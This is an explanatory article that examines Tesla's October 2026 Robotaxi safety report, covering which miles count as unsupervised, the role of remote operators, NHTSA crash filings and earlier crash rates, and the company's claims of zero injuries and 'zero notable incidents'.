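# Tesla's October 2026 robotaxi safety report and its collision-avoidance videos

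## Tesla's robotaxi service and the October 2026 safety report

Tesla, the American electric car maker, runs a taxi service called Robotaxi in which software drives the cars. On 22 October 2026 the company published its first safety report on the service on a new web page. Tesla claims that up to 18 October its taxis had driven about 3.1 million miles without hurting anyone, deploying an airbag, or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. The page also has videos of Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, braking to avoid vehicles belonging to Waymo and Avride, two other companies with self-driving cars on American roads. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, posted about the report on X.

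The detailed figures come from DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a single paragraph on a Chinese technology news site, labelled as automatically generated by an AI model. This is a weak source for a safety claim. Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) partly supports it by describing a weekly Robotaxi safety report from Tesla and citing mileage figures from that report. The three zeros and the comparison with human drivers come only from DoNews. Their wording is translated from an AI-generated summary of Tesla's page, so it is not reliable evidence of Tesla's exact phrasing.

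Tesla may well have put the page up on 21 October, US time. DoNews posted its brief at 17:16 Chinese time on 22 October, when it was a little after 4 a.m. in Austin.

### From a dozen cars to a driverless fleet

Tesla launched Robotaxi in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), the service started with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who could stop the car or take over from the software. Notebookcheck describes the cars as off-the-shelf Model Ys, Tesla's mid-size SUV, running a closed branch of the company's FSD software.

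Tesla uses the name Full Self-Driving (FSD) for two different systems. Private owners get FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance product. They have to watch the road and remain responsible for what the car does. Tesla keeps the Robotaxi branch for its own fleet and intends it to run without human supervision. Tesla publishes safety figures for both systems, which makes it easy to forget that a figure for one doesn't apply to the other.

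The safety monitor's position in the car affected how the service was regulated. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels. At Level 2, which includes ordinary driver assistance, a human must be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the system must perform the whole driving task without relying on a person, including stopping safely when something goes wrong. In the Austin pilot, Tesla moved its employee from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, with a switch that could stop the car. According to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, that move took the system out of Level 2 and brought new reporting duties under the Standing General Order. Under this order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, requires companies to report certain crashes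 of automated vehicles. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA by mid-February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's count.

Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* describes an early service with a handful of available cars, several software mistakes, and a safety monitor in the front seat who had access to some of the controls. If a car with a monitor aboard drives ten thousand miles without a crash, the reason may be the software or the monitor's interventions, and the mileage alone doesn't show which. Tesla therefore separately counts what it calls unsupervised miles, meaning miles driven with no safety monitor in the car.

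Those miles began in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter highly critical of Tesla, dates the first removal of safety monitors to 22 January. Electrek reports that Tesla first moved the monitors into cars that followed the taxis, and only later stopped using them in most cases. In the spring, The Next Web reported that the driverless service in Austin had about 20 vehicles covering 245 square miles of central Texas. By late May, Tesla had 42 vehicles authorised for driverless operation across Texas, compared with 577 for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet.

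Notebookcheck quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as giving a much larger number, saying that Tesla operated about 500 autonomous Model Ys in Austin and San Francisco. Both numbers can be right if most of those 500 cars carried a Tesla employee. Counts of robotaxis and of the miles they drive therefore depend on whether they include cars with an employee on board.

Tesla's Austin fleet seems to have become fully unsupervised in August 2026. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported on the 20th that the city's fleet appeared to be running without anyone supervising from inside. The evidence came from outside Tesla. Ethan McKanna, who runs Robotaxi Tracker, a community website that follows the cars, told The Verge what the site had observed in Austin over the previous two weeks. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026),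 a Chinese summary of that interview, notes that seven months had passed since Musk announced the end of safety monitors in the city. Tesla therefore removed the monitors from some cars in January 2026, but for most of the year a rider in Austin could have been in a car with or without one.

### People outside the car

Tesla also employs remote operators, who can advise a car or drive it over a data link even when its front seat is empty. SAE's standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the system information or a suggestion, such as which way to go around a blocked lane, and the software still does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

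The newsletter Motorhead found that some of the crash reports Tesla filed with NHTSA describe a remote operator driving the car at the time, mostly after it had stopped or could not proceed by itself. It found no evidence of remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Motorhead concludes that Tesla's cars need a remote driver in some situations where the software fails, but it does not conclude that Tesla falls short of Level 4.

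In the safety report, "unsupervised" means that no monitor was sitting in the car. A mile can therefore fit Tesla's definition even if a remote operator drove the last fifty yards. It is unclear from the term alone whether Tesla counts such miles.

### Elluswamy's July claim and the arrival of the Cybercab

Before the October report, Elluswamy announced on 22 July 2026 that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities and two states with "zero notable incidents". According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, he added that any incidents the company had reported involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary".

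Such a claim is hard to check because it depends on what counts as "notable", and somebody at Tesla had judged that none of the incidents was. If another driver runs into the back of a parked taxi, few people would blame the taxi, but a list of crashes would still include the collision. The October report improves on this by covering injuries, airbag deployments and collisions with pedestrians, which an outsider with the right records could in principle count too. Elluswamy's July remark also concerned fault, at least by implication, whereas the October zeros, as DoNews gives them, apply regardless of who caused the incident. An injury would count even if it happened when a truck hit a waiting robotaxi.

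Tesla introduced a new vehicle, the Cybercab, between the two announcements. It had shown a prototype in October 2024, and TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that public rides began in September 2026. At an event for the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September, Tesla also announced that its Robotaxi fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles, James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

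Removing the safety monitor is a bigger step in the Cybercab than in the Model Y because the Cybercab has no driving controls. A Tesla employee in a Model Y can move to the driver's seat and drive it back, but a Cybercab whose software fails needs a remote operator or a tow truck. At the beginning of December, the Cybercab was operating only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on the 10th, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, relays a count of eight crashes in the two months after launch.

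Tesla's safety report covers 3.1 million miles driven by a mixed fleet of Model Ys and Cybercabs, while the videos show Cybercabs. The count starts with the first driverless Model Ys and ends on 18 October, and the Cybercab had carried the public for only about six and a half weeks of that time.

### What Tesla reported

DoNews reports that the fleet covered 4.99 million kilometres (3.10 million miles) in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, but does not specify whether those miles were unsupervised. Lambert gives clearer evidence that they were, describing the weekly Austin figure in Tesla's report as miles with no safety monitor aboard.

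| Event | Robotaxi, to 18 October 2026 | Human drivers over the same distance, as Tesla estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0 people | 9 crashes |
| Airbag deployment | 0 | 4 |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | no estimate in DoNews' brief |

The table lists three zeros but gives human-driver estimates for only two of them. Without an estimate for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, a reader cannot tell whether zero is a good result or what any driver would be expected to achieve over that distance. The units in the first row also differ, because DoNews compares a number of injured people with a number of injury crashes. This doesn't matter while the count is zero, since no injured people means no injury crashes. It would matter once anyone is injured, because one crash can injure several people.

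Researchers use "any-injury crash" to mean one in which anyone involved is reported hurt, however slightly, including another driver with a sore neck. An airbag crash is one in which an airbag deploys, but the count depends on whose airbags are included. If a robotaxi brakes hard and the car behind hits it, the airbag may deploy only in that car, and a company that counts only its own airbags will not record an airbag crash. DoNews describes each event in three or four words without defining these terms, and the definitions could change the totals.

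On the method for the human side there is one phrase: the comparison uses "police data" (警方数据). The general procedure behind a figure of this kind is well known, though. One starts from a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads, usually in crashes per million miles. Multiplying that rate by the miles the robotaxis drove gives the expected count, the number of crashes that human drivers would have had if they had done the same driving:

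expected count = human crash rate × miles driven

Dividing the expected crash counts by the mileage gives roughly the rates that Tesla must have used. Nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million miles, or about one every 340,000 miles. Four airbag deployments is 1.3 per million miles, or about one every 775,000 miles. At the same rates, the expected count for the 380,000 miles in Elluswamy's July announcement would have been about one injury crash and half an airbag deployment. The October comparison is more impressive largely because the fleet had driven eight times as far.

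Police data covers only reported crashes, and many drivers never report theirs. Tesla acknowledges this on the older page where it publishes crash figures for private owners using FSD (Supervised), citing NHTSA's estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of crashes with injuries, go unreported. It also concedes that its method involves "necessary and unavoidable assumptions", because its own data and the government's are collected differently, and that some of the limitations may raise or lower the American average. It still calls the safety gain from FSD (Supervised) "clear and undeniable". Motorhead is much more critical of those older reports and says that their lax methods understate crashes. Neither Tesla's claim nor Motorhead's criticism automatically applies to Robotaxi, since the software, the cars and the people in them differ. But the older page shows that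 Tesla has previously acknowledged the limitations of a comparison with human drivers and then stated its conclusion without qualification.

DoNews also reports that Tesla has extended the service's hours, so the cars now run from 6 a.m. to midnight, and has added Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, to the Cybercab, where passengers can use it by voice to manage their calendar and e-mail. The hours have some bearing on safety comparisons because a fair human benchmark has to cover driving at similar times.

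The October safety report was the first in a weekly series. Robotaxi Tracker takes Tesla's mileage from the reports and compares it with the figures Waymo publishes every quarter. One of its charts showed Tesla ahead in Austin for the week ending 18 October. When someone posted the chart on X and commented that the battle for the city might already be over, Musk replied that "it was never a real contest". Lambert objects that the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's average from the spring, and that Waymo still drove about seven times as many driverless miles nationwide. The exchange was about the size of the two services rather than their safety, but it drew on mileage that Tesla publishes in its safety report.

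### The argument in steps

Tesla's case on the page is short enough to write out in full.

1. Robotaxis drove about 3.1 million miles up to 18 October 2026 with no safety monitor in the car.
2. Over those miles nobody suffered an injury, no airbag deployed, and no robotaxi hit a pedestrian or a cyclist.
3. Human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.
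4. So the Robotaxi service is safer than human drivers.

The first three lines are statements of fact or estimate, each needing different evidence, and the fourth is the conclusion. Checking the miles requires Tesla's logs, or somebody who has seen them, and a clear rule about when a mile counts as unsupervised. Checking the zeros requires a complete list of crashes and the definitions behind the three categories. The obvious source is the federal crash record, where Motorhead finds an injury crash from the driverless period. The nine and the four are calculated figures rather than counts of real events, and their accuracy depends on the crash rate used in the calculation.

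The third premise, the human estimate, depends on the first, the mileage, because the expected number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the miles. A mistake about which miles to include would therefore affect both. If only half of the 3.1 million miles were unsupervised, Tesla's counts would still be zero, but human drivers would be expected to have between four and five injury crashes and two airbag deployments over the remaining distance, so the contrast would be half as large.

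If there had been even one injury, the second premise would be false and Tesla could no longer advertise a clean record. The conclusion might still hold, since one injury crash against nine expected would favour the robotaxis. An error in the human rate, however, could make the comparison worthless even if every zero is correct.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on further assumptions. The first is that both sides of the comparison count the same things, so that a crash that would enter the police data if a human were driving would also enter Tesla's list if a robotaxi were driving. The second is that the human drivers behind the benchmark faced similar streets, speeds, weather and hours. The third is that the difference between zero and nine is too large to be explained by chance, and the same must be true of the difference between zero and four if the airbags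 are to count as separate support. Every company that compares its driverless cars with human drivers has to make these assumptions in some form, but Tesla has to show that they hold for its fleet and the roads it uses.

Tesla's premises describe what happened up to 18 October, but "is safer" describes the service now, and presumably next month too. Tesla must therefore also assume that the present fleet resembles the past one. That would be a small assumption for a steady service, but Tesla was adding cities, longer hours and a new vehicle within weeks of the report. Most of the miles came from the last part of the period, so the record leans towards recent software, which might count in Tesla's favour. But the record is also young, and the Cybercab accounts for an unknown part of it.

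Tesla's figures, if they held up, would support "safer than human drivers" only in the sense that a ride in a Robotaxi was less likely to end in an injury or a deployed airbag than the same ride with an average human driver. They do not compare the Robotaxi with a sober, attentive driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking, who is presumably much safer than the average driver in police data. They also do not cover deaths, which are too rare per mile to assess yet with a fleet of this size. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash in every 80 to 90 million miles.

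The videos show near misses, encounters that would have ended in a collision if no one had braked or steered. The counts above don't include near misses. In the videos, another company's vehicle gets in the way and the Cybercab brakes in time. Tesla leaves viewers to infer that the Cybercab can be trusted to avoid collisions.

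## Which miles the report counts

Tesla counts a mile as unsupervised whenever no safety monitor is in the car, even if the taxi is empty or a Tesla employee follows in a second car.

Miles with a monitor aboard are easy to confuse with unsupervised miles, because the same model of car drove both on many of the same streets. Until late January, a trained monitor sat in the passenger seat for nearly every mile in Austin, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Supervised driving also made up most of Tesla's mileage for a long time. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells Tesla accessories, gives 2.4 million paid miles from Tesla's second-quarter results. The unsupervised total on 22 July was 380,000, so a Tesla employee must have been in the car for at least two million of the paid miles.

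It is unclear whether test drives count. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*, describes a safety rider in the right-hand seat of a Cybercab that Tesla was testing in Austin around the start of July. Those miles shouldn't be in the total, because someone was aboard to watch the car. A test with nobody aboard would meet Tesla's definition, even though the public couldn't yet book the car. A commenter on Electrek's article suspected that Cybercab tests explained part of the jump to one million miles in September. This is a guess, but the announcement, as Electrek reports it, doesn't rule it out.

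Taxis also drive without passengers, on the way to a pickup or back to a depot. Tesla's paid miles exclude this driving, but its unsupervised miles presumably include it. EVWire describes two Texas crashes from a filing covering mid-June to mid-July, and neither robotaxi had a passenger. An empty taxi can injure only people outside it, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one occupant who could be hurt. A larger share of empty miles therefore makes it easier to reach zero injuries.

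The total clearly excludes the miles owners drive with FSD (Supervised). Those miles had passed 10 billion worldwide by May 2026, according to *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？* (吴雨晴, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone. That is more than 3,000 times the October figure.

### The California miles

Six of the seven cities in DoNews' brief are easy to identify. James lists Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as the cities with driverless rides in early September. The Texas Tribune (2026) also counts Austin and five other cities in Texas and Florida. That leaves California, where Tesla runs its service in the San Francisco Bay Area with a human driver in every car.

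California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides who may test or deploy self-driving cars in the state. Tesla holds only the DMV's entry-level permit, which requires a human in the driver's seat. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, reports that Tesla has documented 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016, and none since 2019. Under rules the DMV approved in April 2026, a company needs 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars, according to Fredly (2026), *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

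A company needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. Tesla has a charter permit from the commission, which is why EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) calls the business a limo service. According to a CPUC statement in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, the permit allows a human to drive passengers in a non-autonomous vehicle. Tesla may not carry them in an autonomous one, even with a driver at the wheel. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla. Tesla was still not on the list on 6 December, according to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (2026), an AI-generated article on Sina Finance.

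In support text copied on Mergeek, Tesla calls the Bay Area rides "non-autonomous" and says the safety driver uses FSD (Supervised). A Bay Area mile is therefore much like a mile driven by a private owner using the same system, except that Tesla employs the driver.

So any lawful Robotaxi mile in California must be supervised. Either DoNews' seven cities are the places where the service operates, and the 3.1 million miles come only from the six outside California, or the total includes miles driven with an employee at the wheel.

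Earlier mileage figures favour the six-city reading, because the total should have been higher if Tesla had counted everything. Tesla had 2.4 million paid miles by its second-quarter report and added 620,000 unsupervised miles between 22 July and 3 September. Even at August's daily rate, the fleet would have added another 650,000 by 18 October. That makes about 3.7 million before counting any new miles from California. Lambert's description of the weekly Austin figure as miles with no monitor aboard also supports the six-city reading.

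The total could still include a smaller number of California miles. If 500,000 of the miles were driven there, Tesla's estimate of injury crashes for human drivers over the remaining distance would fall from nine to seven or eight, which would weaken the comparison but not invalidate it.

### How fast the total grew

Tesla has published four totals since July. The first row of the table starts on 22 January, when the company began removing monitors.

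| Date in 2026 | Tesla's total | Word used for the miles | Miles added | Days | Miles per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | unsupervised | 380,000 | 181 | 2,100 |
| 3 September | 1 million | unsupervised | 620,000 | 43 | 14,400 |
| 18 October | about 3.1 million | not specified by DoNews | 2.1 million | 45 | 47,000 |
| 2 December | 10 million | autonomous | 6.9 million | 45 | 153,000 |

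About two thirds of the 3.1 million miles in the October report came after 3 September, and nearly nine tenths came after 22 July. Motorhead puts the driverless total through September at nearly 2 million miles. If that is right, Tesla drove more than a third of the report's miles in the first 18 days of October.

According to James, Tesla said its unsupervised mileage was growing at a double-digit weekly rate. The published totals are consistent with that, implying growth of about 17% a week up to 3 September and 19% a week from then to 18 October. A total that grows by 19% a week doubles in about four weeks, so roughly half of the recorded miles are less than a month old. A software fault that appeared in late September would have had only a few weeks to cause an injury, although the cars drove many miles in those weeks.

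The size of the fleet gives a rough check on the mileage. In mid-July Leiphone found 22 unsupervised cars on Robotaxi Tracker: 17 in Austin, four in Dallas and one in Houston. With about 20 cars, 2,100 miles a day is roughly 100 miles per car, which is believable for a taxi. At that rate, Tesla would have needed about 140 cars in August and 470 between 3 September and 18 October.

The growth is steep but possible, because Tesla had enough cars, provided that it put many more of them into service or drove each one further. Official numbers go back only to 28 May, when new Texas registration rules produced the count of 42 cars in Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Leiphone gives about 102 registered cars in Texas by mid-July. By early September, Electrek reported 45 registered Cybercabs in Austin and about ten times as many Model Ys, though only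 a small fraction of the Model Ys ran at any given time.

Tesla called the miles in its December total "autonomous", but Kothari found it unclear whether they included supervised rides or road tests from before the paid service. Basenor uses the word loosely, crediting the 2.4 million paid miles to "autonomous Teslas" although most of those cars had an employee inside.

The growth rate suggests that the 10 million could count the same kind of miles as the earlier 3.1 million. Growth of 20% a week, barely faster than before, would take the total from 3.1 million on 18 October to 10 million by 2 December. The fleet may be too small, though. The increase would require an average of 153,000 miles a day, or about 1,500 driverless cars at 100 miles each. Kothari gives the whole fleet as just over 1,300, a figure from Robotaxi Tracker that may include Bay Area cars with drivers. The cars could make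 up the difference by each driving more than 100 miles a day.

If Tesla included the two million or more supervised miles from before July in its December figure, the unsupervised total that month was below 8 million. Anyone extending the October comparison with human drivers to the December figure would need to know whether it includes those supervised miles.

### Help from remote operators

The crash reports to NHTSA show some of what remote operators do. Motorhead counts five crashes with an operator at the controls, four of them in cars that had already stopped or got stuck. Leiphone describes two crashes in which the operator was driving at 8 and 9 mph. This suggests that remote driving is a procedure for freeing stuck cars rather than for driving them across town, but two crashes are weak evidence for a general rule.

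Three of Motorhead's five cases date from after 22 January. In all five, Tesla told NHTSA that its automated system was "verified engaged", even though the written account said a person was driving. In two of them, Tesla also did not list the remote operator in the driver field. If Tesla's mileage logs follow the same practice, Tesla counts miles driven by a remote operator as unsupervised miles in its total.

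These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so an operator who steers a taxi around a parked truck without touching it leaves no public record. James notes that Tesla has not released detailed disengagement data, meaning records of when the software gave up control or a person took it. How often operators step in is therefore unknown, as is the number of cars each operator looks after.

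It seems fair to count a mile with remote assistance as unsupervised, since the software still has to notice hazards such as a cyclist coming up on the right. A mile driven remotely by a human is no evidence of how safely the software drives. Electrek takes "unsupervised" to mean that no human anywhere in the chain of command drives the car, but the same article mentions occasional remote control, so not every mile can be unsupervised in that sense.

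The effect on the mileage is tiny. If operators had taken over 10,000 times and driven fifty yards each time, that would be less than 300 miles out of 3.1 million. The effect on the safety record could be larger, because those yards include the places where the software got stuck and a person may have prevented a crash.

If operators watched the cars continuously and could stop them before a collision, the problem would be more serious. They would in effect be remote safety monitors, and this would affect every mile. The crash reports neither describe nor rule out such an arrangement.

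### Where and when the cars drove

Tesla chooses the conditions in which its taxis operate. Passengers have to pick a destination inside the service area shown in the app, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*. The original area excluded airports, as Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* reports. By the end of August 2026 the Austin zone covered about 288 square miles, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi in 2026* (2026), which relies on observers rather than a Tesla announcement. Kothari reports that the zone expanded to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park in December, too late for the October figures.

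The service hours have changed several times. At launch, the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* reports that Tesla extended service to 2 a.m. in September 2025 and later cut it back to 10 p.m. DoNews reports that the service was running until midnight again in October. Basenor suspects that Tesla made the cut because it was still sending monitored cars late at night to people who expected a driverless one. If so, few of the unsupervised miles were driven late in the evening. Under any of these schedules, passengers could not ride between 2 and 6 a.m., when a larger share of human drivers are drunk or tired.

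Weather probably favoured the taxis too. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* mentions limits on the original service in bad weather, and Tesla may well have kept some of those limits. Nearly nine tenths of the miles were driven between late July and mid-October, and all the driverless cities are in Texas and Florida, so the record includes plenty of heat and perhaps some heavy rain, but hardly any winter driving.

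DoNews gives no breakdown by road type or speed, which is a large gap because freeway miles and miles through downtown junctions carry different risks. James notes that Tesla did not even publish a split by city for the first million miles. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the record comes from Austin, where Tesla has had the most practice, and how much comes from cities where the service was new.

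The report also omits the split between Model Y and Cybercab miles, but we can estimate rough bounds. Apart from any tests, Cybercabs can only have driven some of the 2.1 million miles after 3 September. If they drove a tenth of those, which is roughly their share of the registered cars in Austin, they drove about 200,000 miles. Their share of the cars in daily use may have been higher, because many Model Ys stood idle. Even if Cybercabs drove half of the miles after 3 September, Model Ys drove about two thirds of the 3.1 million total.

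## Which crashes the report counts, and the federal crash record

Tesla's three zeros don't rule out crashes. Motorhead counts 24 crashes of Tesla taxis with no safety monitor aboard in federal filings up to the end of September 2026. Apparently 23 of them injured nobody, so they could have happened without affecting Tesla's injury count. The other, in September, sent someone to hospital, according to the filing.

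The broadest count includes every contact, meaning any time the car touches something or something touches it. Loynds mentions a Tesla filing about a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph. A contact is a reportable crash only if it meets the conditions of the Standing General Order, and few reportable crashes hurt anyone. By Motorhead's count, three of the 43 robotaxi crashes in Tesla's filings since July 2025 involved an injury. A passenger can be injured without an airbag deploying, for example by hurting their back when the car hits a pothole, and an airbag can deploy without anyone being hurt.

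Tesla's three counts, all zero, cover crashes regardless of who caused them. They leave out some crashes that are the taxi's fault, such as reversing into a pole at 1 mph, so a fleet could have a crash like that every week and still report zero in all three.

### What Tesla has to report, and when

The Standing General Order covers crashes in which the automated system was in use during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it, according to an NHTSA document on omb.report. A company therefore can't leave out a crash just because its software handed over control shortly before impact. The rule may also explain why Tesla marked its system as engaged in crashes where a remote operator was driving, if the operator had taken over less than 30 seconds before the crash.

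A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, or the crash involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. These categories are close to Tesla's three zeros. Companies report less severe crashes monthly, and a May 2026 Federal Register notice describes a property-damage threshold for those involving automated driving systems. Companies no longer have to file a report for months without crashes.

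The main gap in the federal record is minor injuries. If a passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the five-day rule doesn't apply, and if the car is also barely scratched, the crash may never be reported to NHTSA. The record can therefore disprove a claim of zero injuries but not fully confirm one.

NHTSA also publishes the reports late. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) described June's crashes on 17 August, using reports that companies had filed in July. On the same schedule, the batch NHTSA released on 16 November contains the monthly reports for September and the five-day reports filed up to about mid-October. When Tesla published its safety report on 22 October, the public could probably see crashes only up to August. Minor crashes from the first 18 days of October, when the fleet drove more than a third of the report's miles, should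 come out in mid-December.

Tesla may not have known everything by 22 October. It published the figures four days after the period ended, and a passenger who feels pain after a ride may take longer than that to complain. Injury reports also change, and *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) describes a July 2025 crash in which a robotaxi turning right hit an SUV at 2 mph. Tesla first reported only property damage, then updated the report to say that someone had gone to hospital.

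### Tesla's confidentiality claims

Each crash report includes a written account and fields for details such as location, speed and the worst injury. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold confidential business information from the public version. Tesla used this option to keep every written account private for its first months of robotaxi crashes. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* contrasts this with Waymo and Zoox, which published theirs.

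Without the crash accounts, outsiders could see that a robotaxi had hit a cyclist in September 2025 but not how it happened. EVXL makes the same point about a city bus that struck a stationary robotaxi. The bus driver was almost certainly at fault, but the public fields weren't enough to tell which of the other crashes Tesla's software caused and which other people caused. The secrecy may well have hurt Tesla, since some of the hidden accounts would have cleared its cars.

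Tesla's accounts later became public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that they revealed at least two crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Both happened in Austin with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers aboard. One was in July 2025 and is probably the crash that Electrek had listed as an 8 mph collision with a fixed object that caused a minor injury. If so, a remote operator was driving in one of the service's first injury crashes, which the earlier public data did not show.

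The change doesn't extend to driver assistance. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that federal records on private owners' cars still had redactions in November. This affects the Cybercab too, because NHTSA sorts crashes by the type of system the company reports as engaged. If a Cybercab crashes while a test driver supervises it, that counts as a driver-assistance crash, and Tesla can still withhold the account of what happened.

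### The crashes with a monitor aboard

Electrek lists nine robotaxi crashes in Austin between July and November 2025. Besides those already mentioned, they include a collision with an animal at 27 mph, one with an SUV in a construction zone, and one while the taxi was reversing at 6 mph. Tesla then reported five more from December and January. According to Gioino, the taxi backed into fixed objects in two of them, at 1 and 2 mph, and drove straight into another at 17 mph. The other two involved a heavy truck at 4 mph and the bus.

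Tesla's robotaxis had been in 14 crashes by mid-January 2026. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports no injuries in the latest five and minor injuries in two earlier ones. It dates those two crashes to July and October 2025, but the revised report that Gioino describes would put both in July. Motorhead also counts two injury crashes with monitors aboard, one of which led to a hospital visit.

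The usual estimate of the crash rate is one crash every 57,000 miles, based on these 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Electrek had earlier calculated one every 55,000 miles, based on nine crashes in about 500,000 miles. Neither mileage is a published count of Austin miles. Electrek took its mileage up to November from a chart in Tesla's quarterly results, while EVXL and Gioino give about 700,000 miles for the same date. With that mileage, the nine crashes would come to one every 78,000 miles.

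The 700,000 figure also covers only paid miles, which leaves out driving without a passenger, although some of the crashes happened to empty cars. Counting the empty miles would lower the crash rate. But if the figure includes rides with human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, the Austin fleet drove fewer miles and its crash rate was higher. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of one crash every 50,000 to 100,000 miles.

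Electrek and Gioino compare these rates with those of human drivers and conclude that the robotaxis crashed three to nine times as often per mile. The multiple depends largely on which human crashes are counted. Electrek gets nine by counting only police-reported crashes, which human drivers have about once every 500,000 miles. But human drivers rarely call the police after touching a pole at 1 mph, while Tesla has to report such a contact if the damage is large enough. When Electrek allows for unreported crashes, it estimates that human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, which cuts the multiple to less than four. Even the smaller multiple reflects poorly on the robotaxis, because a monitor was there to prevent crashes.

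By March 2026 the count had reached 17 crashes, at an average speed of 5.9 mph according to Alvarez. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* lists 13 with property damage only, two with no injuries, and two with minor injuries. It puts the automated system at least partly at fault in six. That last number may be unreliable because it comes from a post by the X account TeslaNewswire, and Tesla wrote the underlying crash accounts. Still, those accounts describe several crashes that other people clearly caused, such as one in which a motor scooter ran into a parked robotaxi.

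All 17 crashes happened with a monitor aboard, so the October report doesn't count them. They include the cyclist collision and both injury crashes. If the report had covered the whole Robotaxi service since its launch, Tesla could not have claimed zero injuries or zero collisions with cyclists.

### "Zero incidents" and "zero notable incidents"

Elluswamy first made a stronger version of the claim. Tesla North's *Tesla's Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026) reports that he said on the April earnings call that the unsupervised fleet had "zero incidents" and cited the federal filings. The headline was wrong, since robotaxis with monitors had crashed many times, but the claim about the unsupervised fleet fits the record, in which Motorhead finds no driverless crashes before May.

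After that there were three a month until July. By the next earnings call, on 22 July, Elluswamy had changed his claim to "zero notable incidents" and added that in the reported ones other road users had struck stationary Teslas. June supports him. Alvarez describes two crashes from that month. In Austin, an SUV changing lanes hit a car in the next lane and then the side of a robotaxi waiting at a red light. In Dallas, a parked vehicle reversed into a robotaxi that was parked in an alley. (Motorhead's count for June is three, perhaps because one report came in late.)

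At least one other filing probably doesn't fit Elluswamy's explanation. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported in July that Tesla had filed four more crash reports, including one formally classified as a remote operator collision. Given the usual delay, these crashes would date from about May. If no monitor was in that car, the explanation was already wrong when Elluswamy gave it, because a Tesla employee steering a taxi into something is not another road user hitting a stationary car. Elluswamy may have left such crashes out because he saw them as human error, but if no monitor was aboard, the crash belongs in the record of the unsupervised fleet.

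By late summer, the explanation no longer covered the whole fleet. In August, TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* reported on a taxi that was clearly moving when it hit something. Such a crash can damage the car and the street without injuring anyone or setting off an airbag. It would then leave all three zeros unchanged, but it would be much harder to call "not notable".

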